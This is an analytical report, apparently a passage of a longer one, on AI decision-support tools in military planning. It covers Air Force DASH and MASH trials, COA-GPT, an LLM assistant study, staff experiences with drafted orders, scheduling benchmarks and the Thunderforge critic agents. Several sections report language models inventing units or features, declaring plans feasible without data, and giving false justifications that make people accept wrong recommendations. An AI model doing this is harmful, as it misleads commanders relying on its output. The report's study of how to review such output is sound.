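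Ohlund explained the limits of the comparison in an interview for Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment*. The scenario was designed to take people outside their normal training and put them under stress. One participant was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. Everyone, including the software teams, received about 20 pages of guidance and weapons data beforehand. People often forgot or misremembered details under pressure, while the best tools retained every detail.

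The company behind the 97 per cent figure had also carefully prepared its data, putting the numbers into a consistent form, adjusting the spreadsheets and translating the written guidance into something its software could use. The time of under a minute does not appear to include this work. An operational staff would have to repeat it whenever the guidance changed, and a mistake in it could affect every option the software produced.

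The winning tool's score probably also overstates how good it is, because the tool was chosen after the trial for scoring best. Suppose all seven teams' tools were equally good, with a true viability of 90 per cent, and judges graded 30 options from each. The best score would still average about 97 per cent through luck alone. Luck could not explain the whole gap between 97 and 48, but a headquarters that bought the winning tool should expect somewhat less than 97 per cent of its options to be viable. The Air Force has not published the other tools' scores or the number of options behind either percentage.

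Weather was again largely missing from the software. The simulation could not fully include it, so the organisers used "white carding", in which people announce events such as a closed airfield or a delay. Henley quotes Ohlund as saying that weather was not a primary focus. In SIGNAL Media's *Navigating ‘Human-in-the-Loop’ and ‘Human-on-the-Loop’*, Lieutenant Colonel Shawn Finney, who commanded the squadron that hosted the trial, called weather a key focus and said it was perhaps difficult to write code for. The two officers may have meant different things, since the crews had to deal with the weather even though the software received little data about it.

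This makes the 97 per cent hard to interpret. If a card closed an airfield and a tool kept sending aircraft there, the judges could have marked the option as not viable or judged it only on the data the tool had received. Under the second method, a tool could score 97 per cent while ignoring the weather.

First Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, who took part, described some of the software's outputs as "about 80% solutions" that made a good foundation. This doesn't contradict the 97 per cent, since Nguyen may have used a different tool, and a workable option can still need finishing. But the person who finishes a plan can add faults, so the final version may be less viable than the draft the judges scored.

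### What is public about the scoring

No published account of DASH-3 gives the full test that an option had to pass to count as viable, but several documents give parts of it.

The Air Force's call for proposals for a course-of-action trial, which the procurement website BidNet Direct reposted, lists the organisers' questions. They include how many decision opportunities the person and software together would miss, how accurate their decisions would be, and how confident the person would feel. The Air Force would assess the software on speed, correctness, completeness and user experience.

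After an earlier trial, in September 2024, Colonel Christopher Cannon explained that completeness meant the software had to account for all the available assets and not overlook options that were "physically possible and tactically sound", according to the U.S. Air Force's *Optimizing decision advantage through human-machine team experimentation*. Completeness in this sense does not cover the infrared weapon, which was a bad option that the software included.

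Richards and Arrington (2026), in *The Machine Staff*, take "viable and tactically valid" to mean that a plan could work within limits such as fuel and the composition of the force. This reading is reasonable, but it is not the Air Force's own.

These accounts do not identify the judges or report whether they knew which options came from software. CADET's developers at least disguised the origin of their plans. The accounts also do not report whether anyone simulated the DASH-3 options, which would show if an aircraft lacked the fuel to return.

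### The trials of 2026

In May 2026 the Air Force linked its tools in a trial called MASH, the Multi-Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming. One tool recommended what to do about a target, a second ranked the weapons, and a third built a course of action around the choice. Each run combined tools from three companies, according to DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools*.

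The Air Force asked the battle managers in this trial to act as "expert evaluators", stress-testing the software's logic and reporting its limits to the programmers sitting behind them. Henley's *Space Force Integrates with Air Force in AI Sprint* quotes Captain Adam Sochia, whose team had needed 50 minutes to an hour for one tasking a week earlier but completed five or six in the same time with the software. Some of this gain may have come from a week's practice.

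Henley's article reports that the quality of the courses of action improved during the second week but gives no viability or error rate. Ohlund told DefenseScoop that analysis of the data was still under way. The results could therefore show how much faster the battle managers worked, but not how many faults they found.

Linking the tools compounds their errors. If each of the three makes a sound choice 90 per cent of the time and no later step corrects an earlier one, only about 73 per cent of the finished options will be sound. At 97 per cent per step, the figure is about 91 per cent. Linking also makes an early fault harder for reviewers to notice. If the second tool chooses an infrared weapon in cloudy weather, the third may add tankers, escorts and a precise timetable, which will make the option look more thorough.

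All the companies' tools in the trial had the same user interface. This made them easier to use, but it may also have hidden which company's tool had made each choice. A battle manager who had learned that one tool overlooked cloud would need to know which choices came from that tool to know when to check for cloud.

The next DASH took place in July 2026, and the Air Force announced it on 8 September. A Space Force officer or enlisted member led the crew. The scenarios included geography, logistics and mid-run changes to the rules of engagement, which set out when and how a force may use its weapons. Henley reports in *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration* that software assessed each run as it happened and showed the crew measurements of how the process had gone. The article gives no figures for viability or errors. The logistics and changing rules should make the trial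 a better test of reviewers, if the Air Force publishes how many unworkable options they approved.

### Can the people who scored 48 per cent check the software?

Making a plan and checking one are different tasks, so the DASH-3 result does not show that people reviewing the software's plans would add more faults than they fixed. A battle manager who has to choose an aircraft, a weapon, a tanker and a route in 19 minutes may forget a detail from page 14 of the briefing. The same person has only one fact to remember when asked whether an infrared weapon will work through cloud.

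Reviewers can also make many mistakes and still improve the result. Suppose the best tool offers 100 options, three of them faulty. A reviewer rejects two of the faulty options but also 20 of the 97 sound ones. That leaves 77 sound options and one faulty one, so the share of faulty options falls from 3 to 1.3 per cent. Losing 20 sound options hardly matters if the commander needs only one. Review lowers the share of faulty options whenever reviewers reject faulty options at a higher rate than sound ones.

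Some participants may not have known enough to spot faults in plans that used other services' equipment. Staff Sergeant Jacob Mucheberger, a battle manager in DASH-2, told DefenseScoop that he lacked the training to make full use of that equipment. He could probably recognise a poor choice of reconnaissance aircraft but might not recognise a poor choice of satellite. Software that draws on every service's weapons will often propose something the reviewer knows little about. In those cases, the reviewer has the least outside knowledge to apply, and that knowledge is their main advantage over the software.

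Major General Luke Cropsey, who ran the Air Force's battle-management programmes, favoured narrow uses of AI because people can then keep a fairly good intuition of what the results should look like, he argued in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Grapples with Limitations of AI*. The trials have instead been moving towards linked tools and problems that involve several services.

DASH-2 compared people working alone with people using software. The Air Force has reported how good the options were, but not how many faulty ones battle managers accepted or how many sound ones they rejected. Even a good reviewer would find it hard to stay alert for three faults in 100 options, because people check less carefully when faults are rare.

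### Six thousand options in an hour

In DASH-2, two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions in one hour, about 300 for each of roughly 20 problems. A person spending one minute on each solution would need 100 hours to review 6,000, so a headquarters would need 100 reviewers to keep pace with one tool.

In their call for proposals for the course-of-action trial, as BidNet Direct reproduces it, the organisers predicted more options than people could analyse by hand. They suggested presenting the options as a hypergraph, a diagram in which one link can join any number of items. Such a diagram could show that 200 options all depend on the same tanker, which would be hidden in a list. But if the tanker's airfield had closed and nobody had entered the closure, the diagram would not show it.

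In practice, people will read the top of the list. A reviewer who spends a minute on each of the best three options for 20 problems finishes in an hour and has seen 1 per cent of the total. The rest have been excluded by the software's ranking alone. According to SIGNAL Media, Ohlund calls this arrangement a "human on the loop", in which the computer sorts and prioritises the recommendations and the person makes some final decisions. A ranking that ignores cloud can put an infrared weapon first for every target.

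Reading three options instead of one offers less protection when the options can fail for the same reason. If 30 per cent of options are faulty and the faults are unrelated, all three will be faulty less than 3 per cent of the time. But if all three use the same infrared weapon, one bank of cloud defeats all three. Reviewers should therefore ask for top options that differ in their weapons, bases or routes, much as the Army requires courses of action to be distinguishable.

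A random sample gives a better picture of the whole list. If 5 per cent of the 6,000 options share a fault, a sample of 60 has a 95 per cent chance of including at least one of them. For a fault in 1 per cent of options, the chance is only 45 per cent. The reviewer still has to recognise the fault, but can then search the full list for infrared weapons and remove them all at once. This takes a few minutes, whereas finding them one at a time could take days.

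Rosen and Anderson-Samways warn in *AI Decision Support Systems* that such software produces recommendations that are difficult to verify independently under time pressure. Going by the figures from MASH, a team that completes five or six taskings an hour has 10 to 12 minutes for each, including any review, compared with 50 or more before.

### What to look for

A reviewer can start by asking for a list of the software's inputs. Ohlund's list for DASH-3 was risk, fuel, time, the mix of forces and routes. It left out weather, which a reviewer would notice by comparing the list with a staff's own concerns. A listed input may still have no effect, so the reviewer should also change it and run the software again. If infrared weapons are ranked the same under clear skies and heavy cloud, the software is not using the weather to choose them.

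The trials suggest six kinds of factor to check. Participants reported that the tools made mistakes with weather and failed to recognise a message. The other examples come from the trials' scenarios, their data and the limits on a battle manager's authority, and no public report describes a tool failing because of them.

| Kind of factor | Example | Question for the reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Conditions that weaken a sensor or weapon | An infrared weapon in cloud (DASH-2) | Will each sensor work in the weather expected at that hour? |
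| Events that people announce outside the software | An airfield closure or delay on a card (DASH-3) | Are all the bases and routes in the plan still open? |
| Messages the software does not recognise | A message that a tool missed (DASH-2) | What has arrived since the last run, and has the plan changed to match? |
| The true performance of equipment | Unclassified figures in place of the real ones (DASH-3) | Do the ranges and success rates match the classified data? |
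| Rules that change during the operation | New rules of engagement (July 2026) | Which version of the rules did the software use? |
| Authority to act | Space and cyber actions that an Air Force battle manager cannot order (MASH) | Who has to approve this, and can they do so in time? |

Confusion in battle is harder for a reviewer to ask about. Eliahu Niewood, who directs the Air Force's studies and analysis, said on 30 November 2026 that the service does not really know how to represent the fog of war in its wargames, even for its own side. He suggested that AI could help by imitating individual commanders and operators (Losey, 2026, *How AI Will Change the Way the Air Force Does Wargames*). Until that works, a reviewer can pick the order that most of the plan depends on and ask what would happen if it arrived an hour late or the unit misunderstood it.

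## Plans drafted by language models

Asking for a list of inputs works well with software that can only use the data in its fields, but a language model can write a convincing sentence about fuel even if nobody has given it a fuel figure.

### How a model writes a plan

A language model produces text one word or part of a word at a time, choosing each piece to fit everything before it. To get a battle plan, a planner gives the model a prompt containing the mission, a description of the ground, a list of units and usually some doctrine. The model continues the text with a plan in the requested format. It accepts instructions in ordinary English and, unlike CADET, does not need a separate rule for each kind of task.

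A language model also does not need a table of stocks. CADET's running count would put the battery in the invented matrix 100 rounds below zero after the counter-attack. A language model could instead write that the battery "engages the counter-attack with its remaining ammunition", which sounds sensible but gives a reviewer no number to check.

Current models can do this subtraction, and many work through a problem in writing before they answer. But unless a planner connects the model to a program that tracks the stocks, the model may not start a tally of the shells or carry one from paragraph to paragraph.

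### COA-GPT

The US Army's research laboratory built an early system of this kind, *COA-GPT* (Goecks and Waytowich, 2024). It used OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo and a related model that could also read a map image. The user entered the objective, the positions of four bridges, and the type and position of every friendly and enemy unit. The prompt also contained five sentences of doctrine listing forms of manoeuvre, attack and defence. Within seconds, the model returned a plan with a name, a short description and one command for each friendly unit.

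The prompt told the model to explain why its plan was feasible "within the established time, space, and resource limitations", but the list of units had no field for fuel or ammunition. A model that follows this instruction will declare its plan feasible without any supply data to support the claim. A reviewer should treat such a claim as something the prompt required, not as the result of a check.

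Goecks and Waytowich tested the plans in a modified version of the strategy game StarCraft II. Sixteen friendly units had to cross a river, destroy 17 enemy units and seize an objective. The enemy's ground units defended fixed positions, and its one aviation unit flew a fixed patrol. Each friendly unit received one command and followed it for the whole battle.

The researchers measured friendly losses, enemy losses and a total score. A plan earned 10 points for each friendly unit that crossed a bridge and each enemy unit destroyed. It lost 10 points for each friendly unit that died or retreated over a bridge. None of the measures included supplies, so a force that reached the objective with empty fuel tanks would have scored as well as one that could keep going.

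The text-only version scored higher on average than earlier programs that had learned the same battle by trial and error. The best version came within 3.4 per cent of a human expert's average score. But COA-GPT's plans lost more friendly units than the other methods did. Goecks and Waytowich suggest this was because the expert and the other programs could give new orders throughout the battle. The comparison also rests on only five plans from each version of the system, which the researchers ran ten times each in a game that involves little chance.

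Scores rose after human feedback, but the experiment did not test human review. The researchers gave the same two instructions for every plan, so nobody had to read a plan, find its fault and choose a remedy. The first instruction sent the friendly aircraft against the enemy aircraft, and the second sent the scout to one bridge and most other units towards the enemy artillery. The results show that the model could follow corrections and that these two corrections suited this battle.

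In *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Military Decision-Making Process*, the Italian Army major Gallitelli (2025) objects to the measures themselves. Gallitelli compares the count of enemy losses to the body counts of the Vietnam War and warns that it could favour a plan that destroys the enemy over one that goes around it. The scoring also treats all losses as equal. Losing the force's only reconnaissance unit lowers the score by 10 points, the same as losing one of its nine armoured units.

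*JEV-Star* (2026), which also plays StarCraft II, ties a model's plans more closely to resources. GPT-6 occasionally writes a plan that reserves resources for certain purposes. Ordinary program code then blocks later actions that would violate the reservation, so the commitment does not depend on the model remembering it. The reservations do not cover targets, which units still choose independently, so several may waste their fire on the same enemy. Park and colleagues note that other researchers have put recent models into simulated military crises to study how they respond to an opponent and whether they escalate.

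### An assistant that took up attention

COA-GPT's results encouraged the simulation company CAE and the British defence laboratory Dstl to test a similar assistant with human users. Price, Coutino and colleagues (2025) presented the study, *Evaluating an LLM-based Course-of-Action-Analysis assistant for simulated tactical decision-making*, at I/ITSEC, a military training and simulation conference.

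Ten CAE employees, none with military experience, protected a simulated site against intruders, attacks and accidents. They had a drone, a patrol boat, a security guard, an armed unit and an emergency vehicle. Each person did four ten-minute runs, with few or many threats and with or without an AI assistant. The assistant used one OpenAI model to write an overall plan at the start, a second to suggest the next step as events unfolded, and a third to answer questions.

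| | Without the assistant | With the assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Investigated, 5 threats | 100% | 96% |
| Resolved, 5 threats | 80% | 76% |
| Investigated, 14 threats | 84% | 67% |
| Resolved, 14 threats | 42% | 41% |

The assistant did not help people resolve more threats. When there were 14 threats, people investigated about two fewer per run with the assistant than without it, the only statistically significant difference in the table. Eye-tracking showed that participants spent about a fifth of their time looking at the assistant's text and correspondingly less watching the site, which may explain this. They rarely asked it complicated questions, averaging about one per run.

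The assistant's prompt listed one unit of each type, but when a participant asked for more, it answered, "Yes, we do have additional Armed Units available." It also invented a main entrance on the north side of the site, where there was water.

Price and colleagues did not measure whether participants caught these errors. They read the logs afterwards and judged most of the suggestions credible, but did not score them for accuracy. A participant who tried to send a second armed unit would have found out at once that it did not exist, but staff writing the next day's plan might not find out until the unit failed to arrive.

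The study is weak evidence against assistants in general. The participants were novices, the task was simple enough to do without help, and the models are now old. The assistant did not know where the units were, and users had to read its advice as dense text in a separate window. A better design might avoid the distraction, but a headquarters would need to test this on a busy staff, because the harm appeared only when there were many threats.

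### What staffs have reported

Three accounts describe language models in real staff work or officer education. They cover richer problems than the laboratory studies, but none includes a comparison group or a count of errors.

Captains Chris Lajeunesse, Joseph Palazini and James Tulskie describe an Army training rotation at Fort Polk in an article for the Modern War Institute. They served on a brigade staff in the 101st Airborne Division. In one planning session, the lead plans officer talked through a defensive operation for 20 minutes while other officers added details. Thirty minutes later, an AI tool had turned the transcript into a first draft of the brigade's order. The staff produced three complete orders this way, each in about 23 hours.

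The captains found the tools most useful for extracting tasks and limits from higher headquarters' orders, putting spoken ideas into the Army's format, and keeping timelines and matrices consistent after a change. The executive officer also used one to generate awkward questions, such as what would happen to the artillery plan if the main attack broke through 30 minutes early. The staff did not ask the tools to devise courses of action.

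The drafts contained wrong unit names, invented names for control measures, travel times that were off by 30 to 60 minutes, and phase lines (lines on the map that commanders use to coordinate movement) in the wrong order. The captains call this problem "hidden confidence", because the faulty text was as polished as the rest. A 60-minute error would cause a shortage in the earlier fuel example, where a delivery could be no more than 40 minutes late.

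The captains say section chiefs caught these errors because they refused to trust unchecked output. Their account is good evidence that such errors occur and that officers can find some of them. It cannot show what share the officers found, because the captains could list only the errors somebody noticed. The captains also give no error rate for orders the staff wrote by hand.

*Human-Machine Planning* (Chapa and Cantu, 2025), an article in War on the Rocks, describes a trial at the Marine Corps Command and Staff College in which a small number of students had access to a language model during four planning exercises. Surveys and usage data showed that students used it most in mission analysis, the early step in which a staff works out what its orders require. The few who kept using it in later steps reported better answers, perhaps because the students who found it unhelpful had stopped.

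Students were also keener to use the model outside their own specialty. One artillery officer was much more eager to consult it when playing a sustainment or information planner. This makes sense, since a model's general knowledge is most useful to someone who knows little about the subject. But an artillery officer is also less likely than a logistician to notice a wrong fuel rate. Chapa and Cantu do not report which errors students corrected, so the trial does not show how often students missed errors outside their specialty.

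*MA-Bench* (2026), a test of language models on mission analysis, suggests that users should check supplies especially carefully. The models' answers covered 72 per cent of the required points about constraints, but only 41 per cent of those about forces and resources. The models also made 28 per cent of the mistakes about forces and resources that the graders were looking for. These figures combine strong and weak models, so the best one may have done considerably better. The results fit the captains' experience that a model is good at finding the limits in an order.

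The third account, Denzel's *AI Is Being Misunderstood as a Breakthrough in Planning. It's Not* (2026), describes campaign planning at US Forces Japan, where planners used Anthropic's Claude Sonnet and other models daily. The command has to maintain military readiness, manage an alliance and carry out policy, and these roles compete for attention and resources. The models quickly produced well-organised descriptions of the command's mission, but each one made sense of some roles by playing down another. A polished draft can hide this problem even if every fact in it is correct.

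The planners generated several versions of the plan and looked for where each failed. They concluded that no single description would work and recommended that the commander accept three separate roles, each with its own priorities. Denzel advises showing commanders several versions of a plan and the point at which each fails.

Denzel warns that coherent text can let "unresolved choices hide behind orderly structure", and reports having seen staffs treat AI recommendations as a substitute for a decision. This is one planner's experience, without measurements. Denzel acknowledges that human staffs also write balanced plans that avoid hard choices. One argument is that models make this worse because planners who write a plan by hand spend long enough on it to run into its conflicts. That is plausible, but nobody in these accounts compared how many conflicts remained in drafts by people and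 by models.

### Three paragraphs, six fuel trucks

An invented brigade plan shows how competing demands can survive in good prose.

> 1st Battalion seizes the river crossing by 1000. The brigade's six fuel trucks follow it across and refuel it from 1000 to 1200, so it can resume the attack before the enemy recovers. 2nd Battalion guards the southern flank, where it covers more ground than any other unit. The support battalion sends its six tankers to the road junction and refuels 2nd Battalion there from 1030 to 1230. 3rd Battalion waits in reserve and must be ready to meet a counter-attack from 1100. The refuelling platoon fills the battalion's vehicles from 1000 to 1100.

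A plan drafted by a language model can assign the same six vehicles to conflicting deliveries by calling them the brigade's fuel trucks in one paragraph, the support battalion's tankers in another and the refuelling platoon in a third. A reviewer can miss the conflict because each paragraph is clear and gives a good reason for its delivery. A table listing each vehicle's deliveries makes the conflict obvious.

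| Time | 1st Battalion | 2nd Battalion | 3rd Battalion | Trucks needed | Trucks available |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1000–1030 | 6 | 0 | 6 | 12 | 6 |
| 1030–1100 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 18 | 6 |
| 1100–1200 | 6 | 6 | 0 | 12 | 6 |
| 1200–1230 | 0 | 6 | 0 | 6 | 6 |

A plan can supply enough fuel and still fail because it needs the same trucks in three places at once. If the trucks carry 15,000 gallons in total and the battalions need 14,000, checking the amount of fuel would not reveal the problem. In *Improving Natural-Language Combinatorial-Optimization Accuracy in Resource-Constrained Language Models via Formal Abstractions*, Sharma and Sharma (2026) distinguish resources that a task occupies and then releases, such as trucks, from resources that it uses up, such as fuel. A reviewer has to check how many trucks the plan needs at any one time and how much fuel it needs in total.

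The table also shows that the three deliveries need 30 truck-hours, so six trucks will take at least five hours, plus driving time, however the staff divides them. If the trucks supply the reserve first, it will be ready at 1100, but 1st Battalion will have to wait beside the river and will not be fully fueled until 1300. If they supply 1st Battalion first, it can resume its attack at 1200, but the reserve will not be ready until 1300, two hours late.

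Finding the conflict takes only arithmetic, and a model could probably draw up the table if a planner asked it to list every use of the trucks. Someone then has to decide which battalion waits, and Denzel argues that a commander has to make this kind of choice. The three paragraphs explain why each battalion needs fuel, but not which need matters most, so a commander could approve them without realising there was a choice.

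### How models of 2026 handle limited resources

Early research found that language models could not plan reliably, but that finding is out of date. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) tested models on 360 planning problems without tools. GPT-3.5 solved none and GPT-4.1 solved 20. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245, more than the 234 solved by the best conventional planning program.

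The conventional programs did better on the problems closest to military logistics. In a transport task, the best of them solved 33 of 45 problems and Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 30. In a task about directing exploration vehicles, the scores were 34 and 16. The researchers did not test numeric planning, in which a program has to track quantities such as fuel.

*SCHEDBench* (Sharma and Sharma, 2026) tested how well language models schedule work with limited resources. It gave 13 models 1,132 problems, including projects, factory work and staff rosters. The models could not use tools or write out their working. The best model, GPT-5.5, produced a valid schedule for 56 per cent of the problems, and the next best did so for 30 per cent. In one group of problems, where a project's activities had to share four kinds of resource, GPT-5.5's success rate fell quickly as the projects grew.

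| Activities in the project | Valid schedules by GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|
| 30 | 57% |
| 60 | 23% |
| 90 or 120 | 4% |

A CADET plan can have 500 actions. A single broken limit makes a schedule invalid, so a reviewer could be given a long, invalid draft with just one or two conflicts among many sound entries.

The wording of the problem also mattered. For a sample of 100 of these projects, GPT-5.5 produced 82 valid schedules when the description was plain. When the researchers changed the names, rephrased the sentences and shuffled the order of the limits, it produced 20. A military order is probably closer to the second description, because its limits are spread over many paragraphs and attachments.

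In their other study, Sharma and Sharma had models write code for a solver, a program that searches for a schedule within given limits. Ten of the 13 models produced more valid schedules this way. The table shows results for three of them on the same 300 problems.

| Model | Valid schedules without a solver | Valid schedules with a solver |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.7% | 56.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.3% | 51.7% |
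| GPT-5.5 | 57.0% | 53.3% |

The solver shortened GPT-5.5's valid schedules but did not increase their number. The typical one went from taking 37 per cent longer than the best known schedule to matching it. GPT-5.5 dates from April 2026 and OpenAI has since released GPT-6, so the newest models would probably score higher on both tests.

The main remaining problem with a solver is that it works only on the description it receives. Sharma and Sharma found that models often wrote code that ran correctly but misrepresented the original problem. They reduced these errors by having models describe each problem in a small, fixed vocabulary instead of open-ended code. With this change, the share of valid schedules from a much smaller model, Qwen3.5-27B, rose from 22 to 55 per cent.

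In the fuel-truck plan, a model might treat three names for one group of six trucks as three separate groups, and enter 18 trucks into the solver. The solver's result, that every battalion can refuel on time, would be correct for 18 trucks. A reviewer who relied on it would miss the conflict unless they also compared the solver's list of vehicles with the brigade's and found that 12 of the trucks do not exist.

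## Automatic checks and the work left to the staff

A program could catch the 12 imaginary trucks by comparing the vehicles in the plan with the brigade's equipment list before an officer opens the plan. Software can run several such checks, which together do much of the arithmetic in a review, but none of them can find an error in the equipment list itself.

### Checks before a person sees the plan

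| Check | What goes in | What comes out | Faults it can find | Faults it cannot find |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stock and capacity arithmetic | Opening stocks, use rates, deliveries, numbers of trucks and guns | The time at which each unit runs out, and any vehicle with two jobs at once | Shortages and double bookings | A wrong stock report or use rate |
| Time and range limits | Task times, positions, speeds, weapon ranges and a map | Tasks that start too early, end too late or lie out of reach | Guns that cannot reach their target, or a ship's route across land | A blocked road that is not on the map |
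| Simulation | The plan, an enemy plan and a model of how both sides fight | One possible battle, or a spread of results from many runs | Knock-on effects, such as a late battalion that exposes its neighbour | Anything the model leaves out, and enemy moves that nobody entered |
| A second program that criticises the plan | The text of the plan, sometimes with doctrine and databases | A list of objections in words | Contradictions, missing tasks and doubtful assumptions | Errors in data that both programs use |

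If the battery in the invented matrix fires at a steady rate during the counter-attack, it runs out of ammunition at 1112, 48 minutes before the trucks can arrive.

Checks on timing are just as quick, but they depend on what people mean by a start time. Ground and colleagues had to ask whether an attack starts when the unit sets off, when it enters the area or when it engages the enemy. CADET's users mostly cared about first contact with the enemy, and the developers expected officers from other armies to define the start differently. If an allied staff enters 0900 as the time its battalion sets off, but the program treats it as the time of contact, the plan meets every time limit and the battalion still arrives late by the time the drive takes.

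The reliability of a simulation depends on its model of combat. *AI for Military Decision-Making*, a CSET report (Probasco, Toner and colleagues, 2025), points out that few tactical or operational models that go beyond physics have been adequately validated. A simulation can therefore predict fairly reliably whether a missile will reach a ship, but much less reliably whether an enemy brigade will retreat after losing a third of its tanks.

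Simulations have also been slow to set up. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), a news summary, building a scenario traditionally takes weeks of specialist coding, but AI agents can do it in hours. The research laboratory Johns Hopkins APL (2025) has worked on adding language models to AFSIM, a simulation framework the US military commonly uses. Faster set-up would let a staff simulate a plan while there is still time to change it, but someone would then have to check the machine-written scenario as well as the plan.

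A critic program can find the widest range of problems of the four checks, but its results are the least definite. It might flag that the plan assumes a single counter-attack, which no stock table would reveal. It might also flag something sound, so the reviewer has to judge whether each objection is valid. Reviewers also need to be careful when it finds no problems. Probasco and colleagues cite research showing that language models can produce false justifications for their recommendations, and that these make people more likely to accept wrong ones. A critic's well-argued "no supply problems found" could have the same effect.

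### Thunderforge

The Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit, which brings commercial technology into the armed forces, is developing Thunderforge, a system with critics of this kind. In March 2025 it gave Scale AI a contract for the system, which includes a language model from Microsoft and software from Anduril. The unit had asked for technology that could draft plans, wargame courses of action automatically and compare their advantages, disadvantages and risks, according to DefenseScoop's *Combatant commands to get new generative AI tech for operational planning, wargaming*.

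beSpacific's *Thunderforge Brings AI Agents to Wargames*, which reposts part of an IEEE Spectrum article, describes the design. Several AI agents act as digital staff officers. They criticise a plan from the standpoint of different military domains, working in parallel, and flag weaknesses that the planners may have neglected. The system then combines their analyses for the planners. The developers eventually want it to query internal databases and run military simulations, which would let an agent test an objection against figures instead of only arguing for it.

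US Indo-Pacific Command used online AI tools in the first half of its Pacific Sentry exercise in April 2025. It planned to add Thunderforge's modelling and its assessment of courses of action in the second half, according to Defense One's *INDOPACOM brings AI to wargaming exercise*. The command tested some of Thunderforge's functions in a tabletop exercise that June, according to beSpacific's repost. Neither account reports how many weaknesses the agents found, how many of those were real, or how many the agents missed.

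The project's best-known figure appears in Scale AI's *Test More Courses of Action (COAs) and Plan 36% Faster*, an advertisement for an eBook about Thunderforge and the use of AI in planning. In the advertisement, the company offers to cut "strategic and operational planning time by 36%". *Media Monitor*'s summary of the same promotion makes a narrower claim, that planning teams completed mission analysis 36 per cent faster, with work at least as good as that of control groups. It credits the test to an unnamed "leading defense research organization".

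The difference matters because mission analysis is only one step of planning. An Army manual quoted in the U.S. Army's *Planning* proposes spending 30 per cent of the available time on it. A staff with 20 hours would spend six on mission analysis, and cutting that time by 36 per cent would save about 2 hours 10 minutes, or 11 per cent of the total. Mission analysis also comes before anyone has drawn up a course of action, so the 36 per cent figure doesn't measure whether the software helps a staff find a shortage in one.

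Scale AI's policy paper *Agentic Warfare* acknowledges that senior leaders have no credible proof of which tools improve planning speed, the quality of courses of action or the identification of risks. The company wants every major wargame that uses AI to compare staffs with and without it. Such trials could settle the question if the organisers planted faults in the plans, as the Army could have done with CADET.

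Bryce Goodman, who leads the project, says a language model might produce a convincing plan that sends a warship through Australia. A simple check of the route against a map would catch that error. Goodman worries more broadly about plans that seem thoughtful but have no coherent reasoning behind them. The map check would not detect this flaw in a plan whose ships stay at sea.

### Why two checkers can miss the same fault

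A second checking program is much less useful if it relies on the same faulty data as the first. Suppose two programs each miss 10 of every 100 faults. If their misses are unrelated, only about 1 fault in 100 will get past both. But if 6 of each program's 10 misses come from the same out-of-date stock reports, both programs will miss those 6, and about 6 faults in 100 will get past both. Adding a third program that used the same reports would still leave those 6 undetected.

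Shared errors can come from the model as well as the data. If a language model misreads the three names for the fuel trucks, a critic built on that model may misread them the same way. Assigning critics different roles, such as logistics officer and intelligence officer, changes what they look for but does not correct a misreading they share. A simulation that used CADET's loss formula would likewise match CADET's loss estimates, and the officers whose expectations shaped the formula might also agree with them.

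Modern data systems may make this problem worse while solving another. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) describes air planners who keep separate copies of spreadsheets and slides that are almost impossible to keep up to date. A planner with an old copy might approve a strike on a target that another headquarters has since put on the no-strike list. The paper recommends one shared body of data. This would remove conflicts between versions, but such a conflict is sometimes the only sign that one version is wrong. Probasco and colleagues also warn that one sensor can supply so much of the data on an area that people and computers rely on it too heavily.

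A second check is most useful when it uses a different source from the first. Suppose a battery reports that it has 350 rounds. The supply point's records show that it received 400, and the fire direction centre's log shows that it has fired 90 since, which leaves 310. The program cannot determine which record is wrong, but it can flag the discrepancy for an officer to investigate.

### Typical errors and the judgements left to people

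The three common errors that Ground and colleagues found in hand-made plans are well suited to automatic checking, and CADET has a way to deal with each.

| Error in hand-made plans | What CADET does | What a person still has to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Resources left unused | Tracks how fully the plan uses each unit | Whether the unit is idle by mistake or the commander is holding it back |
| Support promised out of range | Compares distances with the reach of supporting units | Whether to move the support forward, slow the advance or do without |
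| Too many tasks for the force | Looks for a free unit, and labels the task "questionable" if it finds none | Whether to drop a task, borrow a unit or accept the conflict |

A program can spot all three errors by comparing figures it already holds. The judgements left to the staff depend on facts outside the program or on what the commander is willing to lose. For example, a reserve looks wasted in a table of activity, but a program that gave it a task would leave the commander with nothing for an emergency.

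This suggests that software should compare the figures and people should decide what the result means. Similarly, when a course of action is tested, a program can largely calculate whether the plan is feasible, but it cannot work out whether the plan is acceptable until somebody has decided how much the likely losses matter.

CADET's drone model supports the use of automatic checks, because its arithmetic exposed the refuelling and maintenance time that users had left out. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco divide the work of air planning in a similar way. They consider software ideal for allocating aircraft to missions, because parcel companies already solve similar problems every day, but they doubt that it can reliably match weapons to targets and plan the tactics. This is expert opinion, and software may prove able to do more. In the Air Force's trials, judges rated the best tool's whole courses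 of action viable about twice as often as those produced by people.

Other evidence shows that neither the staff nor the software can work alone. The staff have to check the figures the software uses in its calculations, and software could reveal gaps in their judgement. Ground and colleagues found that planners tended to concentrate on the close fight, and that leaders with no experience of attack helicopters undervalued them or left them out. A program could flag a plan that has no task for the helicopters and prompt the commander to explain the omission, which might be justified.

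### One review, in order

The battery example shows how a reviewer might combine these checks. The table adds invented details and gives the evidence for each step.

| Step | In the example | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Confirm the input data | The logistics officer telephones the battery. It fired 30 rounds overnight and has 370, not 400. | Recommended only |
| Read the flags | With the new figure, the program shows that the battery will be 130 rounds short before the delivery at 1200. | Tested on other tasks, where cues helped people find what they expected but distracted them from other things |
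| Look for what is not represented | 2nd Battalion needs the trucks' road from 1200, and the plan has no row for traffic. | Recommended only, though the Air Force's trials show that such omissions occur |
| Vary the most uncertain figure | The counter-attack could take 200 to 300 rounds to stop, so the shortage could be 80 to 180. | Recommended only |
| Decide | Two trucks leave early with 200 of the 400 rounds and arrive by 1030. | Tested with pilots, cadets and others, some of whom accepted bad advice |
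| Record who accepted which risk | The record names the commander who agreed to put the trucks on the road during the counter-attack, with the time and the reason. | Recommended only |

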